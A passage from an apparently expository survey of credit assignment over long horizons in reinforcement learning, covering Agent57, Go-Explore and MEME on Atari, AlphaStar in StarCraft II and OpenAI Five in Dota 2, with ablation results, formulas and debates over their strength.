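- Separate networks estimate the game's rewards and the novelty bonus, so that the larger of the two does not drown out the other.
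- The recurrent network trains on stretches of 160 decisions instead of 80.
- A controller chooses one of the 32 policies before each game. Their discount factors now run from 0.99 to 0.9999, a discount horizon of between seven seconds and 11 minutes.

The controller chooses among the policies with a bandit algorithm. During training it picks one at random half the time. Otherwise it adds a bonus for rarely tried policies to each policy's average score over the last 160 games, and picks the policy with the highest total. It compares policies by undiscounted score, so a policy with a short horizon gets no advantage from its own discounting.

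The ablations separate the problem of rare rewards well from the problem of late rewards. Never Give Up builds on R2D2, which has no novelty bonus. Higher scores are better, including in Skiing.

| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Skiing | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | −229 | −17,098 | 1,236 |
| Human tester | 4,753 | 6,464 | −4,337 | 12,327 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 18,756 | −4,203 | 44,200 |
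| Novelty bonus and separate networks, no controller | 11,540 | 15,195 | −19,818 | 44,771 |
| R2D2 with the controller, no novelty bonus | 3,000 | 0 | −3,851 | 67,306 |
| R2D2 with γ fixed at 0.9999 | 1,665 | 0 | −4,596 | 14,815 |
| Agent57 with one shared network | 7,620 | 2,980 | −4,052 | 43,964 |
| Agent57 with stretches of 80 decisions | 7,967 | 16,403 | −4,279 | 17,254 |

Without the controller, the program beat the human tester at both exploration games but did worse than random play at Skiing. The version that lacked the novelty bonus had the best scores in the table on Skiing and Solaris but failed at the exploration games. Its longer horizon didn't help in Pitfall because it had never found a reward there. On Solaris, the length of the training stretches seems to have mattered most.

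An agent with a fixed γ of 0.9999 nearly matched the human tester on Skiing, but that value made training very unstable on the full set of games. The controller instead adjusted the horizon for each game. It quickly settled on a long horizon for Skiing, while in several other games it started with short horizons and a lot of exploration and lengthened the horizon later.

There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. The results vary a lot between runs, and Agent57's lead over the human tester on Skiing is much smaller than that variation. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reported the best average reached during training. The human tester is also a modest standard, since the human record on Montezuma's Revenge is 1.2 million points.

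Agent57 passed the human tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, about 41 years of non-stop play at a game a person can finish in under a minute. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the noisy returns that come with a high discount factor. Agent57 did learn from a penalty that arrived only at the end of the game, but mostly through repetition.

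### Go-Explore: returning to saved states

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that programs explore badly because they forget how to reach promising places, or fail to get back to them before trying something new. Their method, Go-Explore, works in two phases. In the first, it keeps an archive of situations it has reached:

1. Shrink each screen to a coarse image, so that similar situations count as one.
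2. Pick a situation from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
3. Restore the simulator to exactly that situation.
4. Take 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
5. Add any new situations to the archive, along with the best route to each.

The second phase trains a policy on the best routes with a version of Salimans and Chen's backward method, while the game randomly repeats some actions. These policies averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, 6,954 on Pitfall, −3,660 on Skiing and 19,671 on Solaris, all above the human tester's scores. Agent57 did not face random repeats, and Ecoffet and colleagues criticise its test conditions as too predictable. The first phase avoids most of Skiing's credit-assignment problem because it can keep the complete run that scored best without working out which gates mattered.

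With hand-coded information about the room, the player's position and the keys, Go-Explore averaged 1.7 million on Montezuma's Revenge, more than the human record.

The obvious objection is that real tasks can't be reset to an earlier state. A robot that has dropped a cup cannot return to the moment before. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that RL already depends on simulators for most of its training, so a method may as well use what simulators offer. Resets alone are also not enough. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, reports that a standard tree search, which also returns to earlier states, scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge.

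They also built a version without resets, in which a trained policy plays its way back to the chosen situation. It averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. This only partly answers the objection, because the team tested that version on just those two games and gave it the hand-coded information in both. It also still depends on a world that stays much the same between attempts, so that old routes keep working.

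### Less practice for the same result

In 2022 DeepMind modified Agent57 into a program called MEME, which needed about 200 times fewer frames to beat the human tester on all 57 games (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, *Human-level Atari 200x faster*). MEME did this within 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days of play. The largest reduction was on Skiing, where MEME needed 721 times fewer frames than Agent57.

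For stability, DQN computes its learning targets from an older copy of the network. Information about a reward then spreads back through the value estimates only when the program refreshes that copy, which slows learning over long delays. MEME computes its targets from the current network instead, and skips updates that would push its estimates further from the older copy once they have drifted too far. Removing this change hurt performance more than any other ablation.

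Much of the 41 years Agent57 spent playing Skiing was therefore due to a slow algorithm, not to the delayed reward itself. But Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including all four hard ones, and still had to train a separate network for every game. They list longer-term credit assignment among the remaining challenges.

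## AlphaStar in StarCraft II: thousands of decisions, with help from human games

Unlike DeepMind's Atari programs, which had to find rare rewards by trial and error, AlphaStar started by copying human players. A version trained without human games barely learned to play. AlphaStar's results are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can work out which decisions in a long game led to a win or loss, but poor evidence that it can discover long strategies by itself.

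StarCraft II is a two-player, real-time war game. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, more workers, new technology and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and strategies. They see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout. According to *Learning to Play*, early decisions, such as which units to build, have consequences that appear much later, when the armies meet.

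### The length of a game

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that a typical game lasts about ten minutes. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so ten minutes contain about 13,000 steps. AlphaStar acts on only some of them, and each time it acts, it also chooses how long to wait before it looks at the game again. The wait averages 370 milliseconds, so AlphaStar makes about 1,600 decisions in a ten-minute game and would make nearly 10,000 in a game that lasted an hour.

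Each decision also involves far more options than a move in a board game. AlphaStar picks one of several hundred types of action, the units that will carry it out, a target and how long to wait before its next decision, which gives about 10²⁶ possible choices.

Besides shortening the horizon, committing to a long wait lets AlphaStar save resources. *JEV-Star* (2026) describes a common failure in which a program keeps choosing actions it has enough resources for, and so never saves enough to expand its economy. AlphaStar first learned how long to wait from human games, and RL then adjusted this. *JEV-Star* instead uses one model to pick actions quickly and OpenAI's GPT-6 to maintain a longer plan with spending priorities. Together they won two games against the hardest built-in opponent that does not cheat.

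### Copying human players

The team first trained a network for each race to predict players' actions, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. This raised the Protoss network's win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot, also playing Protoss, from 87% to 96%.

The network also received a summary of the human player's strategy, called z, which contained the build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a list of the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. This let one network learn many strategies without averaging them together. The team blanked out z in 10% of cases, so the network also learned to play without it.

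### Learning from wins and losses

In the reinforcement learning stage, AlphaStar received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. With the discount factor of 0.997 that MuZero used for Atari, a win 1,600 decisions away would count for less than 1% of its value.

A value function learned to predict the result. Vinyals and colleagues trained it with TD(λ), which mixes bootstrapping with later results:

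target(t) = r(t) + (1 − λ) × V(t+1) + λ × target(t+1)

Here r(t) is the reward after decision t, V(t+1) is the next value estimate and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the target uses one-step bootstrapping, and at λ = 1 it is the final result. Even at λ = 0.99, a result 1,000 decisions away has a direct weight of only 0.00004. Unless λ is extremely close to 1, information about who won therefore reaches early decisions mostly through the value estimates.

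To make these estimates less noisy, the team let the value function see what both players could see. AlphaStar does not use the value function during a match, so it had no hidden information when it played people. In a test against fixed opponents, the program won 82% of games when trained with this extra information and 22% without it. Few tasks outside games would let a learner see everything its opponent sees.

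Training the policy posed a different problem, because the program learned from games that a slightly older version had played. A standard correction, V-trace, multiplies the weight of each action by

ρ = min(π_new(a) / π_old(a), 1)

where π_new(a) and π_old(a) are the probabilities that the current and older policies give to action a. These weights multiply along a sequence, so a few actions that the current policy considers unlikely can wipe out everything after them. This happens often in StarCraft II, where many different actions have almost the same effect. Vinyals and colleagues reduced the problem by correcting the type of action, the wait and the other details separately. They left the correction out of the value function's training.

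They also added a new rule, the upgoing policy update (UPGO). It changes the policy in the direction

ρ(t) × [G(t) − V(s(t), z)] × ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t), z)

where s(t) is the situation at decision t and ∇ log π is the change in the network's weights that makes the action more likely. G(t), the "upgoing return", is

- r(t) + G(t+1), if Q(s(t+1), a(t+1), z) ≥ V(s(t+1), z)
- r(t) + V(s(t+1), z), otherwise.

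AlphaStar calculates Q as the reward after an action plus the value of the next situation. So the return follows the actual game until the program takes an action that is worse than its average.

Suppose the value estimates over five decisions are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.10, and the program loses. The drop from 0.40 to 0.10 marks a bad action. For the first action, the upgoing return stops at 0.40, so the action gets a credit of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. If it were judged by the final result, a loss scored as −1, it would get −1 − 0.10 = −1.10. AlphaGo's first RL stage penalized good moves in lost games this way. UPGO avoids this only if the value estimates are accurate.

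Against fixed opponents, a program trained with V-trace alone won 49% of its games. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%.

### Why AlphaStar needed human games

These methods can only assign credit for something the program has tried. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to build and control ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training steers it away from them. The team considered it "highly improbable" that naive exploration would produce the right sequence over thousands of steps to build air units and use them well. According to DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, even a system with strong self-play would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

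Human games helped in three ways during RL:

- Every program started from the imitation policy.
- A penalty grew as the program's action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. This continued throughout training.
- In some games, the program received a z from a random human game and extra rewards for following it. One reward measured how many changes would turn its build order into the human's, and others compared the units and buildings it had made. Each type of reward was active 25% of the time.

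The extra rewards are an unusual kind of shaped reward, because the program receives them for following a human strategy whether or not it wins. They were meant to keep it practising strategies it would otherwise abandon. DeepMind found that RL tends to improve the strategies that are easiest to improve, so the others seem less and less effective and the program stops using them.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data contributed. The ratings below come from matches against a fixed set of test programs, with zero set at the rating of a bot that never acts, so they are not comparable with Go ratings.

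| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the human strategy summaries (z) as well | 1,540 |
| *Built-in Very Easy bot* | *418* |
| *Built-in Elite bot* | *603* |

The version of AlphaStar trained without human data was weaker than the game's Very Easy bot. When training started from a policy that imitated human players, RL without a penalty for departing from human play added only 84 rating points. Adding the penalty raised the rating by another 380 points.

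These tests used a simplified setting, with one map, only Protoss players and 10 billion training steps. At the speed Vinyals and colleagues report, each program in the full run processed nearly 20 times as many steps. A longer run without human data might have done better, and DeepMind's researchers said an early version had beaten the built-in bots through self-play alone, using basic strategies. But the gap in these tests is so large that it is hard to credit RL alone with AlphaStar's strategies.

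A later project, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), supports the same conclusion. DeepMind trained programs only on human replays, without self-play, and they won 90% of their games against the original imitation program. Human replays evidently contain more useful information than a program learns by simple imitation.

DeepNash learned similarly long games of Stratego without human data, so game length alone doesn't explain AlphaStar's dependence on human games. The difference is probably that a beginner in Stratego can find useful attacks by chance with ordinary moves, while a StarCraft II player must gather resources, build the right buildings in order and train an army before seeing any benefit. These steps depend on one another, and AlphaStar learned most of that structure from human games.

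### The league

As in matching pennies, StarCraft II strategies can beat one another in a circle, so AlphaStar's main programs also played against saved copies of earlier programs. They met difficult opponents more often, by the rule

P(opponent B) = (1 − x_B)^p / Σ_C (1 − x_C)^p

where x_B is the program's win rate against B, the sum covers all possible opponents and p sets how strongly the rule favours the difficult ones. With p = 2, a program that beats three opponents in 90%, 70% and 50% of games would play them 3%, 26% and 71% of the time. It would never play an opponent that it always beats.

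The "league" also included programs trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters played only against the main programs, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by all the programs. The team regularly reset many of the exploiters to the imitation policy so that they would look for new attacks. In the simplified setting, the main programs alone reached 1,540 points. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

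Training against old versions of itself improved the program's reliability more than its strength. A program trained by self-play alone reached 1,519 points, close to the 1,540 of one that also played old versions. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the program that also played old versions.

The full league trained 12 programs at once for 44 days, using 32 TPUs for each, and saved almost 900 players. In an earlier version from 2018, some programs got up to 200 years of play, or about ten million ten-minute games. Few other groups could afford this much computing. When an outside team rebuilt the method for *TStarBot-X* (2020), a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days, so the team had to look for a way to train them with less computation. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*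 (2026) describes AlphaStar's computing cost as prohibitive and its generalization as limited.

### Ratings against human players

In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online platform. It played only people who had opted in, and they did not know when they were facing it. Battle.net gives each player a match-making rating (MMR), which is similar to Elo.

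| Race | MMR after imitation only | MMR after 44 days in the league |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

Imitating human games alone put AlphaStar above 84% of human players. After the full training, it was above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe and had reached Grandmaster level, the game's highest league, with all three races. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

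The difference between the two columns is the best evidence in AlphaStar's favour. The networks were the same, and the improvement of more than 2,000 points came from RL, which rewarded winning only at the end of the game. So credit assignment worked over more than a thousand decisions, although human play guided the program's exploration and its value function used information from both players.

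AlphaStar also used no tree search. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) suggests that its recurrent network learned some form of planning by itself. That may be true, but the only evidence is how AlphaStar played. Its developers published no tests of its memory like those done on the Sokoban agent.

### Was AlphaStar too fast?

An earlier version of AlphaStar first made the system famous by beating two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), called MaNa one of the world's strongest players. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, although TLO normally plays Zerg. AlphaStar could also observe every visible unit on the map without moving the camera as a human must.

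Critics objected that AlphaStar had won by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a person can. This matters for long-term planning because fights last only seconds, and a program that wins fights it should lose can do without much of the strategy that people need. In one game, AlphaStar directed Stalkers on three sides at once and beat an army of Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. MaNa thought unit control had decided the matches.

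DeepMind disagreed, noting that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar also took about 350 milliseconds to react. A new version that had to move the camera was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal ratings. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. A few days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's key settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

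Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reports that MaNa had a higher five-second peak than AlphaStar in their second game, 615 APM to 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the middle of a battle, when nearly every action was useful.

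He then examined 15 games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during fights, and he found no clear case above 450. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, its combat APM peaked near or above 500, without misclicks. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he was cautious because he judged by eye what counted as combat and was not an expert player. His comparison is still more informative than DeepMind's averages, which include quiet minutes when speed hardly matters.

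Speed is a poor explanation for AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating on Battle.net. In consultation with professional players, DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a camera. It averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute (APM) depending on the race, less than its human opponents. Korzekwa found that the fastest bursts in the replays he checked reached about 380 APM and did not occur during combat. TLO, who advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, said its control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman.

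The limits seem to have weakened AlphaStar, or else its ten early wins overstated its strength. Vinyals and colleagues calculated TLO's rating as 6,334, higher than AlphaStar's with any race. Blizzard's formula gives him a 54% chance of beating the Protoss version, 69% against Terran and 81% against Zerg. An earlier AlphaStar had beaten him 5–0. Part of the difference may have arisen because the first matches were easier for AlphaStar, with only one map and one race, and because TLO was playing an unfamiliar race.

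Speed may even get in the way of learning strategy. In another ablation, tightening the limit on actions made AlphaStar weaker, but so did loosening it. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that when programs can take more actions, their training goes more toward refining unit control and less toward learning a variety of strategies.

### Good execution, weak adaptation

With the speed limits in place, critics turned to AlphaStar's decisions. Korzekwa reports that players who found its anonymous games saw mistakes that skilled people almost never make. AlphaStar blocked itself into its own base with buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept to a failing plan. In one game it trapped new units behind its own buildings. Terran players can lift many buildings off the ground, but AlphaStar destroyed one and immediately began rebuilding it in the same place. A version from halfway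 through training played that game, but critics saw similar weaknesses in the final one.

Experienced players who studied the replays said that AlphaStar had excellent production and unit control and a few sound plans for each race, but rarely scouted the opponent's buildings and changed its plan in response. They blamed the league, where the Zerg programs had settled on early attacks, so the Terran and Protoss programs got little practice against a Zerg player who builds up for a long game. Like KataGo with the ring of stones, AlphaStar was weak against strategies that its training opponents had seldom used.

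Others think this goes too far. AlphaStar scouted early in some games, once to check for a particular building, though its developers agreed that its scouting was weaker than the rest of its play. Diego Schwimer, a professional who advised DeepMind, said AlphaStar's strategies and style were entirely its own. A former semi-professional argued that human players also rely mostly on trained reactions during a game and work out new strategies between games. On that view, AlphaStar should be compared with a player who arrives with a prepared plan, though it could not prepare a new one between games because its training had ended.

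AlphaStar's best-known strategic idea was to build more workers than a base needs so that raids do less damage. MaNa copied it in a later game, and it seemed to help. But by late 2020, after about a thousand more games in the top Korean league, one follower of that league knew of no professional who had adopted it as a defence against raids.

Korzekwa concludes from the matches that either AI can plan for the long term and balance competing priorities, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities don't require much of them. The ablations make the second possibility more plausible for StarCraft II, because a network that only imitated people, with no reward for winning, already played better than most of them. RL then made the program much stronger, but nobody measured how much of that improvement came from better strategy and how much from better execution.

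### Opponents who could practise

Vinyals and colleagues say that their Battle.net test does not directly measure whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and the team changed accounts to keep it hidden. This was a sensible way to estimate its strength against ordinary opponents, but it could easily miss a weakness like KataGo's, which an attacker found by practising against a fixed copy of the program.

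The league offers some indirect evidence that AlphaStar was harder to exploit. Its main exploiters, which did much the same job as the KataGo attacker, fared worse against the main programs as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles of three programs in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that included an exploiter and only about 200 among the main programs alone, so later main programs rarely lost to earlier ones. But the exploiters all began from the imitation policy and may have missed attacks unlike anything in human games.

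AlphaStar looked weaker in the few games where people had some chance to adapt. In January 2019 MaNa won a rematch against a version that used the camera and had trained for only seven days. He repeatedly threatened AlphaStar's base with a transport carrying Immortals, and each time AlphaStar moved its whole army back to defend. One Phoenix, a flying unit, could have shot the transport down, but AlphaStar never built one. Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training were the main causes, though he could not rule out that the earlier versions had the same flaw.

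In November 2019, visitors to Blizzard's convention BlizzCon queued to play AlphaStar and mostly lost, according to *Take That, Humans!*. AlphaStar also beat Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, four games to one there. It played Protoss, its best race, in three of the five games, and Serral played without his own equipment or a warm-up. Two of his losses were very close. In the game he won, AlphaStar played Terran and kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, even while Serral's late-game army was destroying them.

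A streamer who played it at the event, also without preparation, reportedly won seven games out of ten and seemed to have worked out how to beat it by the end. These series were short and informal, but they agree with what the computer scientist Dave Churchill told Scientific American, that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program so far but was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. DeepMind declared the challenge complete, and David Silver, who co-led the project, said the lab might stop there instead of trying to match the very best players.

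## OpenAI Five in Dota 2: a direct test of the horizon

AlphaStar's training gave a win full value however far away it was, so its results don't show how much a long horizon helped. Researchers at OpenAI tested the effect of the horizon on OpenAI Five, a program from about the same time that learned the team game Dota 2. They continued training one skilled agent with several horizons and compared the results. They also searched the program's memory for signs of what it would do next.

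In Dota 2, two teams of five fight on a map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one character, called a hero, who collects gold and experience, buys items and grows stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, the "ancient", and usually has to destroy several towers on the way. Each team sees only what is near its own units and buildings.

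A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five picks an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, so a game contains about 20,000 steps, compared with about 1,600 decisions in a typical AlphaStar game. The step count exaggerates the difference because most actions, such as ordering a hero to walk somewhere, have little effect individually, though some strategies play out over a whole game (OpenAI, 2018).

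### Learning in two-second pieces

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the program with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method. One network produces both the action probabilities and the value estimate V. PPO then calculates each action's advantage, which measures how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

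advantage(t) = δ(t) + γλ × δ(t+1) + (γλ)² × δ(t+2) + …

where δ(t) = r(t) + γ × V(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward after step t, and λ is 0.95. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how far one update can move the policy. The weights in the sum shrink quickly, to about 0.35 for a surprise 20 steps (2.7 seconds) after an action and less than 0.01 for one 100 steps after the action.

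The training window for the memory is even shorter. The program's recurrent memory lasts the whole game, but training traces errors back through only 16 steps, about two seconds, while rewards may be minutes away.

The value function V connects moves to rewards that come much later, as it does in AlphaStar. Suppose several heroes gather near an enemy tower that will fall a minute later. If V has learned that such positions often lead to a fallen tower, its estimate rises as they gather, and the formula credits the moves that brought them there. But training cannot directly teach the memory to store a fact for use five minutes later.

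Splitting games into short pieces kept the training data recent. A training game could take up to two hours, and an early version of the system waited for complete games before learning from them. By then the data was thousands of updates out of date, and learning from it was often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines playing the games sent their data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play.

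OpenAI Five started from random weights and used no search. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. OpenAI put its total training at about 45,000 years of play over ten months, or roughly 500 million 45-minute games.

### Varying the horizon

Berner and colleagues expressed the discount horizon in game time:

H = T / (1 − γ)

The horizon is H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the length of a step, 4/30 of a second, and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9993, H is 0.133 / 0.0007, or about 190 seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives it as 180 seconds, which matches a γ of 0.99926 before rounding.

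They took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training separately at five different settings.

| Horizon | γ | Worth of a reward 1 minute away | Worth of a reward 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 0.9970 | 0.26 | 0.000002 |
| 90 seconds | 0.9985 | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| 180 seconds (unchanged) | 0.9993 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 720 seconds | 0.9998 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

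Each version then played against the agent as it was when the extra training began. The version that kept the 180-second horizon was the control, because extra training alone could make an agent stronger. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, but the gains shrank at the longest horizons. The team published the win rates only as curves, so the size of each gain is hard to state exactly. They concluded that the training could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes, or 2,700 to 5,400 steps.

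The experiment tested whether a skilled agent could refine its play, not whether an agent could learn from scratch with a long horizon. The team chose this design because they expected only skilled agents to plan far ahead. The starting agent had already discovered the useful strategies and could estimate the value of a position about three minutes ahead. An untrained agent with a 12-minute horizon would face much noisier returns before it had learned to win a fight. OpenAI avoided that problem in its main run by gradually raising the horizon from 1 minute to 14 minutes.

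A second full training run suggests that most of the benefit of a longer horizon came from the first few minutes. The agent from this run, Rerun, trained for two months in the final version of the game environment, with a horizon that started at 180 seconds and was later raised to 360. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, whose horizon was 840 seconds. Berner and colleagues concluded that the increase from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important. Rerun also had the advantage of never having to adapt to changes in the game or the network, but an 840-second horizon was clearly not necessary to play at that level.

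The horizon experiment also used rewards that arrived throughout the game. It measured how well the agent balanced many rewards over several minutes, an easier task than learning from a single reward 12 minutes away.

### What the designers supplied

The team chose the shaped rewards at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 to every hero on the team |
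| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 to every hero, depending on the tower |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 to every hero |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 to the hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 to the hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 to the killer |

Killing an enemy has a negative reward because it also brings a lot of gold and experience, which the program already counts. The penalty brings the total down to a sensible level. Three adjustments then change the raw numbers:

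- The program subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes, so that the two teams can't both gain by cooperating.
- It multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger over a game, and without this correction the large rewards of the late game would dominate training. After 30 minutes, a barracks is worth about 1.3 and a win is still worth 5.
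- A setting called team spirit, τ, mixes each hero's own reward ρ with the team average: r = (1 − τ)ρ + τ × average(ρ).

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing, at τ = 0.3 that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training because heroes learn basic skills faster when their rewards depend mostly on their own actions.

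These rewards helped, but they did not always track winning. While debugging the network, a researcher found that setting 128 of its learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Training had missed this improvement, probably because the shaped reward stayed about the same. At one stage the agents preferred to move as a group of five in a single lane, one of the three main paths across the map. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up resources elsewhere. OpenAI added a penalty for leaving assigned lanes, though it made little difference in a later ablation.

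Hand-written scripts made some of the long-term decisions instead of the network. They chose the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and they controlled the courier that delivers items. Choosing what to save gold for is one of the slower decisions in the game, because an expensive item helps only minutes later. AlphaStar learned its equivalent, the build order, from human games. OpenAI randomly varied the item lists in training so that the agent would meet opponents with different equipment, and this randomization was the only part of the system that used data from human games.

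OpenAI Five also played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which made choosing a team much easier. There are 4,900,896 ways to pick two teams of five from 17 heroes, and OpenAI calculated the network's estimated chance of winning for every one. A program then chose each hero on the assumption that the opponents would make their best replies, so the system did use explicit look-ahead in this one phase. Irpan (2019) pointed out that this method would not work with the full pool, which allows about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

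A larger pool of heroes would also have slowed training, but it is unclear by how much. In early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed progress by only about 20%. However, when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the agent reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the added heroes. It was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before its last big match.

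### Training on wins and losses alone

To find out how much the shaped rewards mattered, Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment with a reward only for winning or losing and a horizon of one hour (γ = 0.99996). The agent learned much more slowly than with shaped rewards, but it reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On that scale, random play scores 0 and a hand-written bot that can beat beginners scores around 100. The version that beat the world champions scored 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games, so 155 is far from professional strength.

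The agent played the opening poorly but had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game. One would expect this if credit spreads backward from the final result and had not yet reached the early decisions.

OpenAI had earlier tried the same thing in a one-against-one version of the game. Learning only from wins and losses, the agent trained about ten times more slowly and reached semi-professional level, with a rating of 70 compared with 90 for the best version with shaped rewards. These experiments are better evidence than the horizon experiment of learning from a distant result, although neither agent came close to the main system's strength.

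### Reading the agent's aims from its memory

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans inside the network. They trained hidden state decoders, small networks much like the Sokoban probes, to predict future events from the agent's memory. Each decoder predicted one kind of event, such as whether a hero would help destroy a particular tower, reach a certain place or die.

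The training label for an event is

y(t) = max(γ × y(t+1), x(t))

where x(t) is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900, a horizon of two minutes. If a tower will fall in 30 seconds the label is 0.78, and if it will fall in a minute the label is 0.61. The training data came in pieces of 34 seconds, so the event often lay beyond the end of a piece. In that case the decoder's own prediction at the end of the piece stood in for the missing future, as in bootstrapping.

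Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They measured recall, the share of real events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms. They plotted both as curves instead of giving numbers. Predictions of the agent's own attacks on buildings reached their best after about 10,000 parameter updates, while predictions of the enemy's attacks were still improving at 56,000. As training went on, the decoders also predicted events correctly further in advance. The team concluded that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, although they wrote "minutes" in the abstract.

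In a game against the world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In another case, the decoders stopped predicting an attack when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower. Some predictions were wrong. Two heroes seemed set to destroy a tower until the human players chased them away, and computer-controlled units destroyed it half a minute later.

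The evidence for planning is weaker here than in the Sokoban work. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with probes that saw only the board, and they changed the agent's behaviour by editing its plans, but Raiman and colleagues did neither. A good human spectator can predict that five heroes walking toward a tower will attack it, so the decoders may have picked up the agent's representation of the situation rather than an intention. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and those predictions can't reflect the agent's own plans.

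Even the generous reading, 90 seconds, is much shorter than the 14 minutes over which the agent counted rewards. Most of the agent's longer-range knowledge is probably in its estimates of who is winning. In the first game against the champions, it estimated its chance of winning at 95% after about 18 minutes, about 20 minutes before the game ended.

### Losses, then a win over the world champions

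In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two games to professionals at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship. The games lasted 52 and 46 minutes, and according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both.

Critics said the program lacked strategy. WIRED's *Pro-‘Dota 2’ Players Fend off Elon Musk’s AI Bots—for Now* (2018) reported that it got more kills than the Brazilian team paiN but wasted chances to collect the resources it needed to win. Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, described such programs as "reactive". Susan Zhang, who worked on the project, told WIRED that the bots had no mechanism to plan more than 14 minutes ahead, which contributed to their weak long-term strategy. Her colleague Jonathan Raiman suspected the opposite problem, telling Synced (2018) that the program's preference for long-term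 goals might have left it with less gold early in the game.

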